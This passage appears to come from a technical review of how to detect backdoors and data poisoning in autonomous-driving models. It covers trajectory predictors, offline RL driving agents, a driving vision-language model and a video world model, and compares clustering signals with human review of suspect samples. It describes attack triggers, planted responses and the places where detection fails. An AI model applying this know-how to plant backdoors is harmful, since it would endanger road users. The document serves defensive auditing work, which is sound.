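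The detector also compares classes and examines only those with an unusually strong shared direction. Without that step, its false-alarm rate rose from under 2% to between 47% and 63%. Four or five manoeuvre groups give it little to compare, so an auditor should use the remainders to decide which scenes to view first, not to delete samples automatically.

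## How detection varies with the trigger and the planted response

A poisoned sample usually has a trigger in the past, often in another agent's movement, and a planted response in the target's recorded future. Clustering recorded futures uses only the response, so if an attacker combines the same planted braking with four different triggers, the clusters should be much the same each time. If the attacker keeps the trigger but plants a right turn instead, the poisoned samples move to a different part of the data.

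A network's activations can reflect the trigger as well as the planted response, because the trigger is part of the input. Activations are unlikely to separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the model has barely learned the backdoor, and how well it learns the backdoor depends largely on the trigger.

### How well the model learned each trigger

For this comparison, Messaoud and colleagues trained the trajectory predictor Autobot on nuScenes with one type of trigger at a time and braking as the planted response. The table gives ADE and FDE in metres. In the two middle columns, the errors are distances from the planted path, so low values mean the model learned the backdoor. The last column gives the errors on clean data, where a model trained without poison has an ADE of 3.5 and an FDE of 7.8.

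| Trigger | With trigger, 10% poisoned | With trigger, 30% poisoned | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial: car 25 m ahead | 5.6 / 12.9 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9 |
| Spatial: car 25 m behind | 5.9 / 13.7 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9 |
| Temporal: braking car, random position | 6.4 / 15 | 4.1 / 8.8 | 5.2 / 11.9 (at 30%) |
| Temporal: fixed slow-fast-slow pattern, random position | not stated | 2.9 / 4.9 | 3.8 / 8.7 (at 30%) |
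| Behavioural: car copying another car | 2.9 / 8.4 | 2.4 / 8.2 | within 0.05 / 0.07 of the clean model (at 10%) |

A model that has never seen the trigger misses the planted braking by about 8.4 metres on average and 21 metres at the end. These figures follow from the researchers' remark that 10% poisoning with the braking car reduced the errors by only 2 and 6 metres. Compared with a model that has never seen the trigger, every trigger had some effect at 10% poisoning, and the braking car had the least.

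A trigger car behind the target worked almost as well as one ahead, although drivers react mainly to what is in front of them. An auditor therefore can't look for the trigger only among vehicles that the target had reason to react to.

Of the two temporal triggers, the braking depends on the car's initial speed and so looks different in every scene, while the slow-fast-slow pattern is always the same. The model learned the fixed pattern better and with less damage to its ordinary predictions. However, the fixed pattern is harder for an attacker to use on the road, because the car has to reproduce it at the right speed.

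The behavioural trigger had the lowest average error, but its final error of 8.2 metres was higher than that of the spatial triggers at 30%. This fits poorly with the researchers' description of the error as very low. The model may have reproduced the start of the braking but not the end. The researchers did not pursue this trigger because an attacker would have to coordinate two moving cars.

In a closer study of composite triggers, 5% poisoning was enough for the model to learn them. When the trigger appeared, the model's predictions moved away from the target's true path. With planted braking, the FDE against the true path rose from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. With a planted curve, it rose from 8 to 11.7 metres, and the ADE rose from 3.5 to 4.6 metres.

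Even a model trained only on poisoned samples never reproduced the planted paths exactly. Its errors stayed above two metres for braking, and for the curve they were not much lower than the clean model's ordinary error. Predictions of a planted path are therefore more scattered than the planted paths in the data. If an auditor has both the dataset and the model, clustering the recorded futures should produce a tighter group than clustering the model's predictions.

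Another experiment suggests which part of a composite trigger the model used. The researchers removed the agents' past movement during training and kept only their last positions. At 10% poisoning, the ADE with the trigger rose by 2 metres, so the model had relied on the movement. At 30%, it rose by only 0.3 metres, so position was almost enough. The trigger a model learns can therefore be cruder than the one the attacker designed, and it may change with the poisoning rate.

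### Why hard triggers raise errors in normal traffic

When a model cannot distinguish poisoned scenes from similar clean ones, it has to compromise between them. Suppose a share a of these scenes is poisoned, and the model makes one prediction that minimises squared error. Its best prediction is a weighted mean of the two outcomes:

$$\hat y = a\,y_{\text{planted}}+(1-a)\,y_{\text{clean}}$$

If D is the distance between the planted and clean paths, the error is aD on the clean scenes and (1 − a)D on the poisoned ones. These errors add up to D, so adding more poison reduces the error on poisoned scenes but increases it on clean ones by the same amount. An attacker can lower both errors at once only with a trigger that the model can recognise.

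The spatial triggers illustrate the compromise. If a tenth of clean scenes happen to have a car about 25 metres ahead and D is 8.4 metres, then at 10% poisoning slightly more than half of the scenes with a car in that position are poisoned. The model is therefore wrong by about 4.4 metres in the clean ones, which adds only 0.4 metres to the average error over all clean scenes. Messaoud and colleagues also measured a rise of 0.4 metres, but the tenth is a guess and the agreement may be a coincidence.

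A model's average error can hide large errors in a small group of scenes. Clustering the differences between the suspect model's predictions and a trusted model's could expose them. Ordinary cars that happen to be in the trigger position would activate the backdoor, and the resulting differences should be similar because they all point towards the planted response. No published experiment appears to have tried this with a spatial trigger.

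The errors are probably more widespread with a braking car at a random position. If the model could not recognise the trigger at all, 30% poisoning would move every prediction 30% of the way towards the planted path, or about 2.5 metres. Measured clean ADE rose by 1.7 metres, from 3.5 to 5.2. Messaoud and colleagues call this suspiciously high, and a developer who knew the model's usual score would very likely investigate.

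Clean error gives the strongest warning when the attack works badly. Composite triggers raised it by less than a metre, and a new city or a different mix of traffic could easily do the same. A high clean error justifies an inspection, but a normal one does little to rule out the triggers that an attacker would prefer.

### What the clustering test covered

Messaoud and colleagues tested clustering only on composite triggers, not on the spatial, temporal or behavioural triggers in the table. They chose composite triggers because the model learned them well and a single attacker could perform them.

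The missing tests may matter little for recorded futures. The braking formula was the same for every trigger, so the planted paths should form similar clusters regardless of the trigger. The choice of scenes could make some difference, because a trigger 25 metres behind the target needs a suitable stretch of road. This may exclude certain junctions or speeds and change the mix of planted paths.

The result does not apply in the same way to activations or predictions, because at 10% poisoning the model had learned little about the braking car. In that case, recorded futures would be the better choice.

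An auditor can also look for the trigger directly by clustering the past movements of the surrounding agents. This looks most promising for the slow-fast-slow pattern, because every poisoned sample contains the same movement. After the auditor rotates and shifts the paths into a common frame, the copies should nearly coincide. For a behavioural trigger, the auditor could search each scene for two agents whose movements match unusually well. Cars in a queue also move alike, so this search would produce many false positives. Both ideas are inferences from how the triggers work, and neither has been tested.

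Detection also depends on the planted response. With five predictions per scene, a model trained without the backdoor missed the planted braking by 3.3 metres on average and 6.6 at the end. For the planted curve, the errors were 2.7 and 7.5 metres. Because the curve is closer to normal predictions on average but farther away at the end, clustering end points should work better for curves than clustering whole paths with every point weighted equally. A curve may also take the car off the road, which a map check can detect, whereas a braking car stays in its lane.

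How common the planted response is in clean data probably affects detection more than its shape does. If the attacker wanted the model to predict steady driving straight ahead when the target should brake, the planted paths would fall into the largest cluster.

### Activation clustering in a lane-keeping task

Most tests of activation methods on driving use systems that control a vehicle. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned the data for a lane-keeping task in the CARLA driving simulator and for three simulated robots. The systems used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, the system that does the driving) learns from recorded situations, actions and rewards without practising during training.

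The trigger in the lane-keeping task was a small white square in a corner of the camera image. The planted response was whatever action would make the car drive badly in that situation, so it varied from sample to sample. The poisoning rate was 10%. The researchers searched for poisoned samples with activation clustering and flagged any cluster that held less than 35% of the samples.

They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned samples that the method flags:

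$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average score across activation clustering and spectral signatures was 0.34 for driving and 0.14 for robot control. Activation clustering alone scored 0.42 on driving, which implies about 0.26 for spectral signatures.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, flagging samples at random gives a precision of about 10%. Flagging a random 35% of the data gives an F1 of 0.16, and flagging everything gives 0.18. The average for robot control is therefore no better than chance. The driving average is better, but it averages over sharp differences between the nine training algorithms that Gong and colleagues compared.

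The table shows activation clustering results on the driving task. The last two columns give the agent's driving score without the trigger and with the trigger present for 20 time steps. The best agent trained on clean data scored 440.

| Training algorithm | Precision | Recall | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 100% | 100% | 419 | 216 |
| IQL | 89.3% | 100% | 420 | 379 |
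| TD3+BC | 92.0% | 91.4% | 49 | −18 |
| BC | 52.3% | 100% | 400 | 207 |
| PLAS-P | 7.7% | 34.0% | −34 | −104 |
| SAC-off | 8.1% | 9.4% | −16 | −135 |
| AWAC | 0% | 0% | 31 | −54 |
| BCQ | 0% | 0% | 221 | 23 |
| BEAR | 0% | 0% | 22 | −65 |

For four of the nine algorithms, at least half of the flagged samples were poisoned, and the method found nearly all the poisoned samples. For the other five, it did no better than random inspection. The average precision of 39% is not typical of either group.

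The three agents that drove best all produced useful clusters. An agent that has learned the task may organise its activations more clearly, but nine algorithms on one task are too few to establish this, and the agent trained with TD3+BC drove poorly and still gave a good result. The IQL agent's driving hardly suffered when the trigger appeared, yet its activations separated the poisoned data almost perfectly, so a clear cluster can reveal tampering without indicating how dangerous the backdoor is.

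Given this split, it may help to train several models on the same suspect data. If an auditor picked three of the nine algorithms at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least one produced a useful cluster. If each model flagged one cluster, inspecting seven samples from each would take at most 21 inspections. However, random inspection needs only 44 at this poisoning rate, so the saving would hardly justify training three models. Gong and colleagues did not report detection at lower rates, where the method could save more work.

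They suggest that the white square made the driving data easier to separate because it contrasts with the surrounding pixels. A braking car has no such contrast. The robot tasks may be a better comparison for trajectory prediction, because their triggers were changes to three velocity readings. On these tasks, the average precision of activation clustering was 10.4%, 5.1% and 18.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another study of simulated robots, also found activation clustering largely ineffective.

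Clustering the planted actions would probably fail here because they differ from one situation to the next. Checking the rewards may work better. The poisoned samples combine harmful actions with high rewards, so an auditor who knows the reward formula could recompute the rewards and compare them with the recorded ones, without any clustering.

### Activation clustering in a congestion controller

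*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) uses triggers closer to those of trajectory prediction. It poisoned a controller for a self-driving car that smooths out traffic jams. In the basic test, 21 simulated vehicles circled a 230-metre track. The controller received the speed and position of its own car and the car in front, and it chose an acceleration. The trigger was a particular combination of the two speeds and the gap between the cars.

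One backdoor made the self-driving car brake, which brought back the traffic jams. Another made it speed up and hit the car in front, so that the other driver could claim on the insurance. The second backdoor's trigger was centred on speeds of 4.02 metres per second for the self-driving car and 1.99 for the car ahead, with a gap of 2.36 metres between them. This attack caused a crash in all 20 test runs.

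Wang and colleagues used 80,000 genuine samples and 800 with a trigger, a poisoning rate of about 1%. Activation clustering did not separate the trigger samples from the genuine ones. The silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data.

The plots of the activations are better evidence than the two scores, because they show where the trigger samples lie. If the first score covers the whole mixed dataset, the 800 trigger samples can change the average by at most 0.02 as long as the clusters stay the same, so almost any backdoor at this rate would give similar scores. Both scores are far above the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggested for suspicious image classes, so an auditor who applied it here would flag clean data as suspicious.

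Before applying spectral signatures, the researchers separated the samples with acceleration from those with deceleration. This resembles sorting driving data by manoeuvre before clustering. The trigger samples still lay within the range of the genuine ones, so sorting alone may not expose a trigger made of ordinary speeds and distances.

The planted outputs were ordinary too. In the crash backdoor, the car accelerated gently, at 0.66 metres per second squared. This was wrong only because the car ahead was 2.36 metres away and the gap was closing at about 2 metres per second, which would lead to a collision in roughly 1.2 seconds. An auditor who clustered accelerations alone would miss the backdoor. An auditor who calculated the time to collision for every sample, then listed those in which the car accelerated despite an imminent collision, would probably find it quickly. This is an inference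 from the reported figures, as the study did not try that check.

Evidence from trajectory prediction itself is also discouraging. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (CVPR 2024) found that poisoned and clean samples did not separate in a trajectory predictor's internal representations.

### Triggers made of several vehicles' movements

A trigger can also be spread over several vehicles. In the main example from *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, two cars pass the self-driving car at the same time, and it suddenly turns left. The study, published at NeurIPS in 2025, tested six combinations of trigger and response on five driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator. The agents received the car's heading, its speed, and lidar-based information about its surroundings.

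The planted response here is an action by the self-driving car, so an auditor would cluster that car's future path or its steering and braking commands. Sudden left turns on a straight road should be rare in clean data and may form a distinct cluster. If the dataset contains many junctions, the auditor would first have to separate turns that follow the road from turns that leave the lane. The study does not test this.

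If the trigger is two cars overtaking with unusual timing, clustering each car's path separately would probably miss it, because each manoeuvre is ordinary on its own. The auditor would have to describe the two cars together, for example by their positions relative to the self-driving car at each moment. But 20 surrounding cars form 190 pairs, so it is more practical to find suspicious responses first and then check whether the same pair of movements precedes them.

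The researchers noticed that a simple version of the backdoor also activated when only one car passed, a situation that looked very similar to the trigger from the agent's viewpoint. Such accidental activations could help an auditor, because single overtaking cars are common in ordinary test drives and a sudden turn would be conspicuous. But the researchers found a way to reduce these activations, so their absence does not rule out a backdoor.

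### Triggers in images and text

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take camera images and a written question and answer in text. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that combines graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language from the rest of the data, such as Chinese instead of English. The backdoor activates only when both are present, and the model then inserts the attacker's content into an otherwise plausible-sounding answer.

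The researchers tested two sizes of a model called DriveVLM at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The attack succeeded 86.67% of the time on average in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one, with false activations averaging 0.19% and zero, respectively. The poisoned models also scored higher than the original on most measures of answer quality, so a developer watching only for falling scores would have had no reason to be suspicious. One measure, BLEU-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose by 5.49 points.

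Clustering vehicle paths could not find this backdoor in the training data, because the planted response is text. The answers could be clustered instead. A language model can convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means can group these lists as it groups paths. If the attacker inserted similar content every time, the poisoned answers might end up in the same cluster. Splitting each answer into sentences first would help, since most of a poisoned answer is harmless.

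When the trigger is the language of the question, sorting questions by language may work better than clustering. If nearly all the questions are in English, the auditor can list the others and read their answers. In a multilingual dataset, the auditor could compare the answers to equivalent questions across languages. A graffiti trigger is harder to search for because graffiti is common on real city streets. No published work has tested these suggestions on driving data.

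### When the planted future looks ordinary

In June 2026, Shuai and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor whose planted future looks normal. They poisoned a video world model, which predicts future images and passes its internal representation of the future to a second model that plans the car's path. Each training sample had four frames from the past and four from the future. In the poisoned samples, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared in the past frames, but the future frames showed the original road without the rider, so the model learned to predict that the rider would disappear.

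The researchers left the self-driving car's recorded paths unchanged and trained the planning model only on clean paths. Even so, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the planning model planned to keep going in 90.3% of tests in which the car should have slowed or stopped for the rider, compared with 17.5% when the world model was clean. In 86.2% of tests, the rider vanished from the predicted images and the planning model planned to keep going.

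Clustering the recorded futures could not find these samples. Their paths and future images are genuine, so they lie wherever the original samples did. The usual quality checks did not reveal the poisoning either. In normal traffic, the error of the planned paths was lower after poisoning (33.8) than for the clean model (37.2), and the image quality score improved slightly.

However, an auditor could look for the inconsistency between the past and future frames. A program that detects road users could compare the last past frame with the first future frame and collect everyone who disappears. If the auditor excludes those who went behind a truck or out of view and clusters images of the rest, riders in the same yellow clothing should end up together. This clusters on the trigger because there is nothing in the response to group.

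Simpler comparisons might find the tampering even sooner. The 28,130 training samples were cut from 20-second recordings, so neighbouring samples probably share frames. The same moment may fall in the past of one sample and the future of another, and the inserted rider would then appear in only one of the two copies. The auditor could also compare the images with the lidar data and the annotated boxes, where the rider would be missing unless the attacker had altered those too. These checks are inferences from how the researchers built the samples.

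Clustering the predictions may still work if the auditor has recordings with the trigger. A trusted model would keep the rider in its predictions, while the suspect model would predict an empty road. Similar objects can also activate the backdoor. A rider in blue vanished from the predictions in 34.2% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, compared with 92.5% for the intended rider. So the auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, but would probably find nothing using a test set without any similar riders.

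Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one trigger, so the success rates may not apply to other systems or triggers. Path clustering would have the same difficulty with any backdoor whose planted future is a genuine, ordinary recording, regardless of the success rate.

### Which signal to cluster

The table lists the signal that seems most useful for each kind of backdoor. Recommendations with no test result in the last column are inferences.

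| Trigger | Planted response | Signal to cluster | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a set position | Braking | Recorded futures; gaps between suspect and trusted models in normal traffic | No clustering test; clean ADE rose from 3.5 to 3.9 m |
| Braking car at a random position | Braking | Recorded futures | No clustering test; at 30% poisoning, clean ADE rose to 5.2 m |
| Fixed slow-fast-slow pattern | Braking | Recorded futures; past paths of surrounding agents | No clustering test |
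| Car copying another car | Braking | Recorded futures; pairs of matching past paths | No clustering test |
| Composite, such as braking at a set position | Braking or a curve | Recorded futures | Messaoud and colleagues: fewer than 200 inspections at 5% poisoning, compared with 90 at random |
| White square in the camera image | Harmful actions that vary | Activations from several models | Gong and colleagues: useful clusters for four of nine algorithms |
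| Combination of speeds and gap | Ordinary acceleration or braking | Acceleration together with time to collision | Wang and colleagues: activation clustering failed; no test of the suggested signal |
| Two cars passing at once | Sudden turn by the self-driving car | That car's own path or commands | No clustering test |
| Graffiti and a change of language | Attacker's content in a text answer | Meaning of the answers, sorted by language | No clustering test |
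| Oncoming rider in yellow | Ordinary clear road | Images of road users who disappear | No clustering test; recorded futures are genuine |

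## Reviewing a cluster by eye

Whichever signal the auditor clusters, a person must still check the scenes for tampering. Messaoud and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people can recognise planted paths. Experiments on poisoned images and on searches for rare targets suggest that reviewers would miss some planted paths and flag many genuine ones.

### What the reviewer should see

To find a trigger, the reviewer needs the map and the past movement of every agent, including those behind the target. An animation is better than a still image because it shows which car braked first.

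Where camera footage exists, it can settle a case quickly. If the recorded future shows a car stopping but the video shows it driving on, the recorded future is false. The footage can also reveal that a vehicle in the data was never there. Messaoud and colleagues inserted a car into the scene for their spatial triggers, and they note that inserted cars may collide with others. The reviewer should therefore look for boxes that overlap or have no matching car in the images.

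The screen should show several members of the cluster beside matched samples from outside it. In the matched samples, the target should have a similar initial speed and be on a similar road. If the cluster contains braking cars, some of the matched cars should brake too. Otherwise the reviewer will mostly see how braking differs from steady driving, and may mistake an ordinary cause of braking for a trigger.

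### Why a single path proves nothing

A car that stops on an empty street may be dropping off a passenger or looking for an address. The path of a planted stop can look exactly the same, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart from one scene. Seeing the same stop in many unrelated scenes is much better evidence of a backdoor.

Suppose the reviewer opens ten scenes from one cluster, each from a different recording, and in eight of them a car behind the target brakes just before the target stops. If this happens before only 5% of comparable stops elsewhere, the probability of seeing it at least eight times by chance is

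$$\sum_{i=8}^{10}\binom{10}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,10-i}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-9}$$

The reviewer did not choose the event in advance and may have considered many others. But even with 1,000 candidate events, each as common as this one, the chance that any would fit so well is below one in 500,000.

A link this strong can also arise naturally, since pedestrians stepping into the road precede stops in unrelated scenes. The reviewer can search the whole dataset for the event and compare what the targets do next in each supplier's recordings. Drivers stop for pedestrians in all of them. If targets stop when the car behind brakes in one supplier's data but drive on in everyone else's, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

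### Questions to ask about a cluster

The reviewer can begin by asking whether the recorded future is physically possible. Impossible jumps usually come from data errors, but a formula can also produce braking that is too hard for a real car. Messaoud and colleagues gave the distance that their braking trigger car covers in t seconds as

$$x(t)=v_0\left(t-\frac{t^2}{2t'}\right)$$

where v₀ is the initial speed and t′ is the time the car takes to stop, which they set to two seconds. The deceleration is v₀/t′, so a car at 5 metres per second slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, and one at 20 slows by 10. The second figure is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road.

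The planted braking response follows a similar formula. The reviewer can plot each car's deceleration against its initial speed. Points close to a straight line through zero suggest that one formula produced the paths. Real drivers brake according to the distance they have, so their points should scatter. Messaoud and colleagues mention that an attacker could also use a recording of their own driving. In that case, small irregularities such as a slight wobble might recur from scene to scene.

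Next, the reviewer checks whether the road explains the movement. The map may show a stop line or a bend, but the colour of a traffic light may be visible only in the footage. For sideways movements, the researchers' assumed sizes are a useful guide. They assume that a lane is at least 2.8 metres wide and a car is 1.77 metres wide. A car centred in a 2.8-metre lane has about half a metre on each side, so even a small planted curve takes it over the line.

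Leaving the road is a stronger sign, though 5% of the untampered nuScenes samples also did so. With planted curves, the share rose to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to about 17% at 30%. Both figures imply that roughly 45% of the planted curves left the road. If the same fraction did so at a poisoning rate of 5%, about a third of all off-road samples would be planted, and 12 random draws from them would be about as likely to include a planted sample as 90 draws from the whole dataset. The check does not help with planted braking, which lowered the off-road share to 4% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to 3% at 30%.

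If the road doesn't explain the movement, another agent may, but people often disagree about which agents matter. For *CausalAgents* (2022), five people reviewed each scene in a set from Waymo and marked every agent that might affect the self-driving car's decisions. Most of the marked agents were chosen by all five, but 24% were chosen by only one. The reviewers were told to include doubtful cases, which probably increased the disagreement. Still, a single reviewer who sees no reason for a stop may have missed one.

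When neither the road nor the traffic accounts for the movement, the reviewer looks for an event that the scenes share. Here too, people reach different conclusions from the same scenes. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested tools that group images on which a classifier may do badly. Different users formed different hypotheses about the same group, and even when a description fitted most of the group's images, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all of them. A reviewer can guard against these problems by forming a hypothesis on half of the cluster and testing it on the other half.

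Finally, the scenes may share a source or an editing history. The auditor can list each scene's recording, annotator and date of last change, and compare the cluster with the rest of the data. If one contractor handled 10% of the dataset but 90% of the cluster, the auditor should ask for that contractor's original files. The auditor can also check where the scenes were recorded. A right turn crosses oncoming traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left, but not in Boston, so the same unexplained right turn in both cities is odd.

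### Can people recognise poisoned samples?

In the most direct test, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies to inspect images. It used 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and a different attack poisoned 10% of each set. Three people inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one. They saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

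| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | more than 86% |

The reviewers also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. For the attacks that changed only the image, they did hardly better than flagging a random tenth of the set, which would miss 90% of the altered images.

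Driving data seems to fit the first two rows, because a planted future is a changed label. Recognising a single planted path without footage may be closer to the third row, though, because a false future is harder to spot than a wrong image label. The experiment used one image dataset and no moving scenes, so it cannot show which rows fit driving data better.

False alarms matter at least as much as misses. Suppose a reviewer with a miss rate of 10.8% and a false-alarm rate of 9.13% inspects 10,000 paths, of which 50 are planted. The reviewer would flag about 45 planted paths and 908 genuine ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. In a cluster of 80 paths, half of them planted, the same reviewer would flag about 36 planted paths and four genuine ones. Real clusters would probably give more false alarms, because their genuine paths resemble the planted ones.

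Research on lane changes suggests why genuine driving so often looks unexplained. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020), 72 people each watched 30 clips of highway traffic around Madrid. A red box marked one vehicle, and participants pressed a key as soon as they thought it was changing lanes. On average they reacted 1.2 seconds after the manoeuvre had begun, even though the researchers had made the task easier by removing clips that were hard for people to interpret.

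A reviewer auditing the data has an easier task, since they can watch everything that happens afterward and replay it. But if people cannot see most lane changes coming, many genuine lane changes have no visible cause at the moment of prediction, so the lack of a visible cause is weak evidence of tampering.

The participants also reported lane changes that never happened, usually after the vehicle moved slightly within its lane. On average, each person made this error in 1.85 of the ten clips without a lane change, compared with only 0.6 errors in the ten clips for each direction of lane change. Experienced drivers were more accurate, which is a reason to choose reviewers who drive regularly.

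### Missing what is rare

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a reviewer of random samples sees 199 genuine paths for every planted one. People miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have studied mostly in medical and security screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

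Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

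The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. But the effect also appears within laboratory studies, including some with road scenes. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. When participants learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%.

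If the hospital figures applied to driving data, a reviewer would miss 30% of planted paths in a random sample but only 12% in a cluster where half the paths were planted. Clustering would then reduce the number of draws needed and also make the reviewer more likely to spot each planted path drawn.

The benefit may be smaller. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Experts were affected about as much as novices. Small studies found larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

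A reviewer who expects a cluster to be poisoned may therefore flag more clean examples as well as more poisoned ones. In the hospital study, false alarms rose from 20% to 27% when cancers were common, although this difference could be due to chance. In a cluster of genuine emergency stops, every extra flag would be an error.

Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people learned the right answer after every image, which an auditor's reviewer normally can't do. In Song and Wolfe's analysis, the effect was less than half as strong without feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one by one without feedback and widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer of random driving samples might similarly begin to flag increasingly gentle braking.

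The stronger argument for reviewing clusters is that seeing similar paths side by side could make reviewers both better at recognising tampering and more willing to report it. An auditor could test this by showing the same planted paths one at a time to some reviewers and in groups to others.

### Innocent clusters

Some of the clusters that look most suspicious will consist of rare but genuine driving, such as the slow-fast-slow cars in nuScenes. A reviewer should clear such a cluster if its examples share neither a preceding event nor an editing history.

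Labelling errors are harder to dismiss, because the recorded future is false. If an annotator loses sight of a car behind a truck and leaves its box in place, the car appears to stop. If two cars side by side have their identities swapped, each seems to swerve into the other's lane. When preparing their clips, Quintanar and colleagues discarded some lane changes because the vehicle was far away or its identity was ambiguous.

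A fault in an annotation tool can repeat such an error hundreds of times in one contractor's data, which looks very much like poisoning. But the two usually occur in different circumstances. Tool errors should occur with blocked views, long distances or crowded scenes, whereas planted responses appear with the trigger. In either case, the auditor should correct the false future or remove it from the training data, but they need to know the cause before accusing a supplier.

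### Testing the reviewer with known samples

An auditor can measure a reviewer's performance by hiding planted samples, or seeds, among the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already used in airports that projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system tells screeners at once when they have found a fake weapon, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could audit their radiologists in a similar way.

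For driving data, the auditor alters some recorded futures in a copy of the dataset, lists these altered samples (seeds), and counts how many the reviewer flags. The copy must never be used for training. The list should also include some genuine emergency stops and U-turns to measure false alarms. A reviewer who flags 18 of 20 seeds has an estimated hit rate of 90%, but with so few seeds the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The auditor can use 68% when calculating how many samples to inspect.

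Scattered seeds test only whether a reviewer recognises single paths. To test the review of clusters, the auditor has to plant a group of similar futures after the same mock trigger, run the clustering again and see whether the reviewer finds the link between the trigger and those futures. The auditor can test an AI model that judges driving scenes in the same way.

Seeds can also improve reviewers' performance, but the gain may not extend to targets unlike the seeds. Becker and colleagues asked people to look for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Adding 50 known targets with feedback to 250 ordinary images raised the hit rate on the ordinary images. In another experiment, people looked for both T and O, and when all the seeds were Ts, they found more Ts but no more Os. An auditor who seeds only planted braking may therefore train reviewers to overlook curves, and the measured hit rate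 will not apply to curves. The seeds should cover several responses, including mild ones.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less encouraging result. It compared having two people check every image with having one person check every image after adding enough seeds to raise the share of targets from 4% to 44%. Both methods took the same amount of work. With simulated tumours, seeding increased both hits and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling targets from non-targets. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial observers in the double-checking condition of each experiment.

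A second reviewer may not find what the first one missed. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, and Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps when targets are rare. A second reviewer may be more useful for checking suspected backdoors. Because people notice different causes, the second reviewer can look for an innocent explanation in the flagged scenes without knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

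Tired or bored reviewers probably miss more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Seeds spread through the day can show when a reviewer's performance drops and they need a break.

### Trusting the ranking too much

Ranking clusters by suspicion influences how a reviewer judges them. Radiologists face the same problem with software that marks possible cancers. Patterson and Kunar (2024) explain in *The message matters* that such software helps when it is right, but that people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when it is wrong. In an audit, a reviewer might find fault with harmless scenes in the top cluster and hurry through planted scenes further down.

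Searching each image before seeing the computer's marks can reduce this effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who worked in this order missed fewer targets overall, with no increase in false alarms. Forceful warnings can also help. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild reminder that the software makes mistakes had no effect, but a stronger message reduced over-reliance.

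An auditor can mix scenes from suspicious clusters with random ones and ask a reviewer for a verdict on each before revealing its source. The reviewer then sees the cluster and matched samples side by side, labelled only A and B, and writes down any difference. If the reviewer can't tell which group the software flagged, the ranking cannot affect their judgement.

### Human review or automatic removal

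Because people often err, some auditors may prefer to let a program delete suspicious samples. Viewing the whole nuScenes training set would take about 1,070 hours at two minutes per scene, and a program applies the same rule to every sample. Zeng and colleagues make a strong case for automation with images. Their program looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, then keeps the part a model can learn consistently. Every image it kept was clean under a wide range of attacks.

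People are also poor at certifying data as clean. If 5% of samples are planted and a reviewer has the error rates from the image experiment, about 0.6% of the samples they approve will be planted. A set of 100 approved samples would have a 46% chance of containing at least one planted sample, which is enough to seriously weaken some defences. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones reduced the share of poison that a detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

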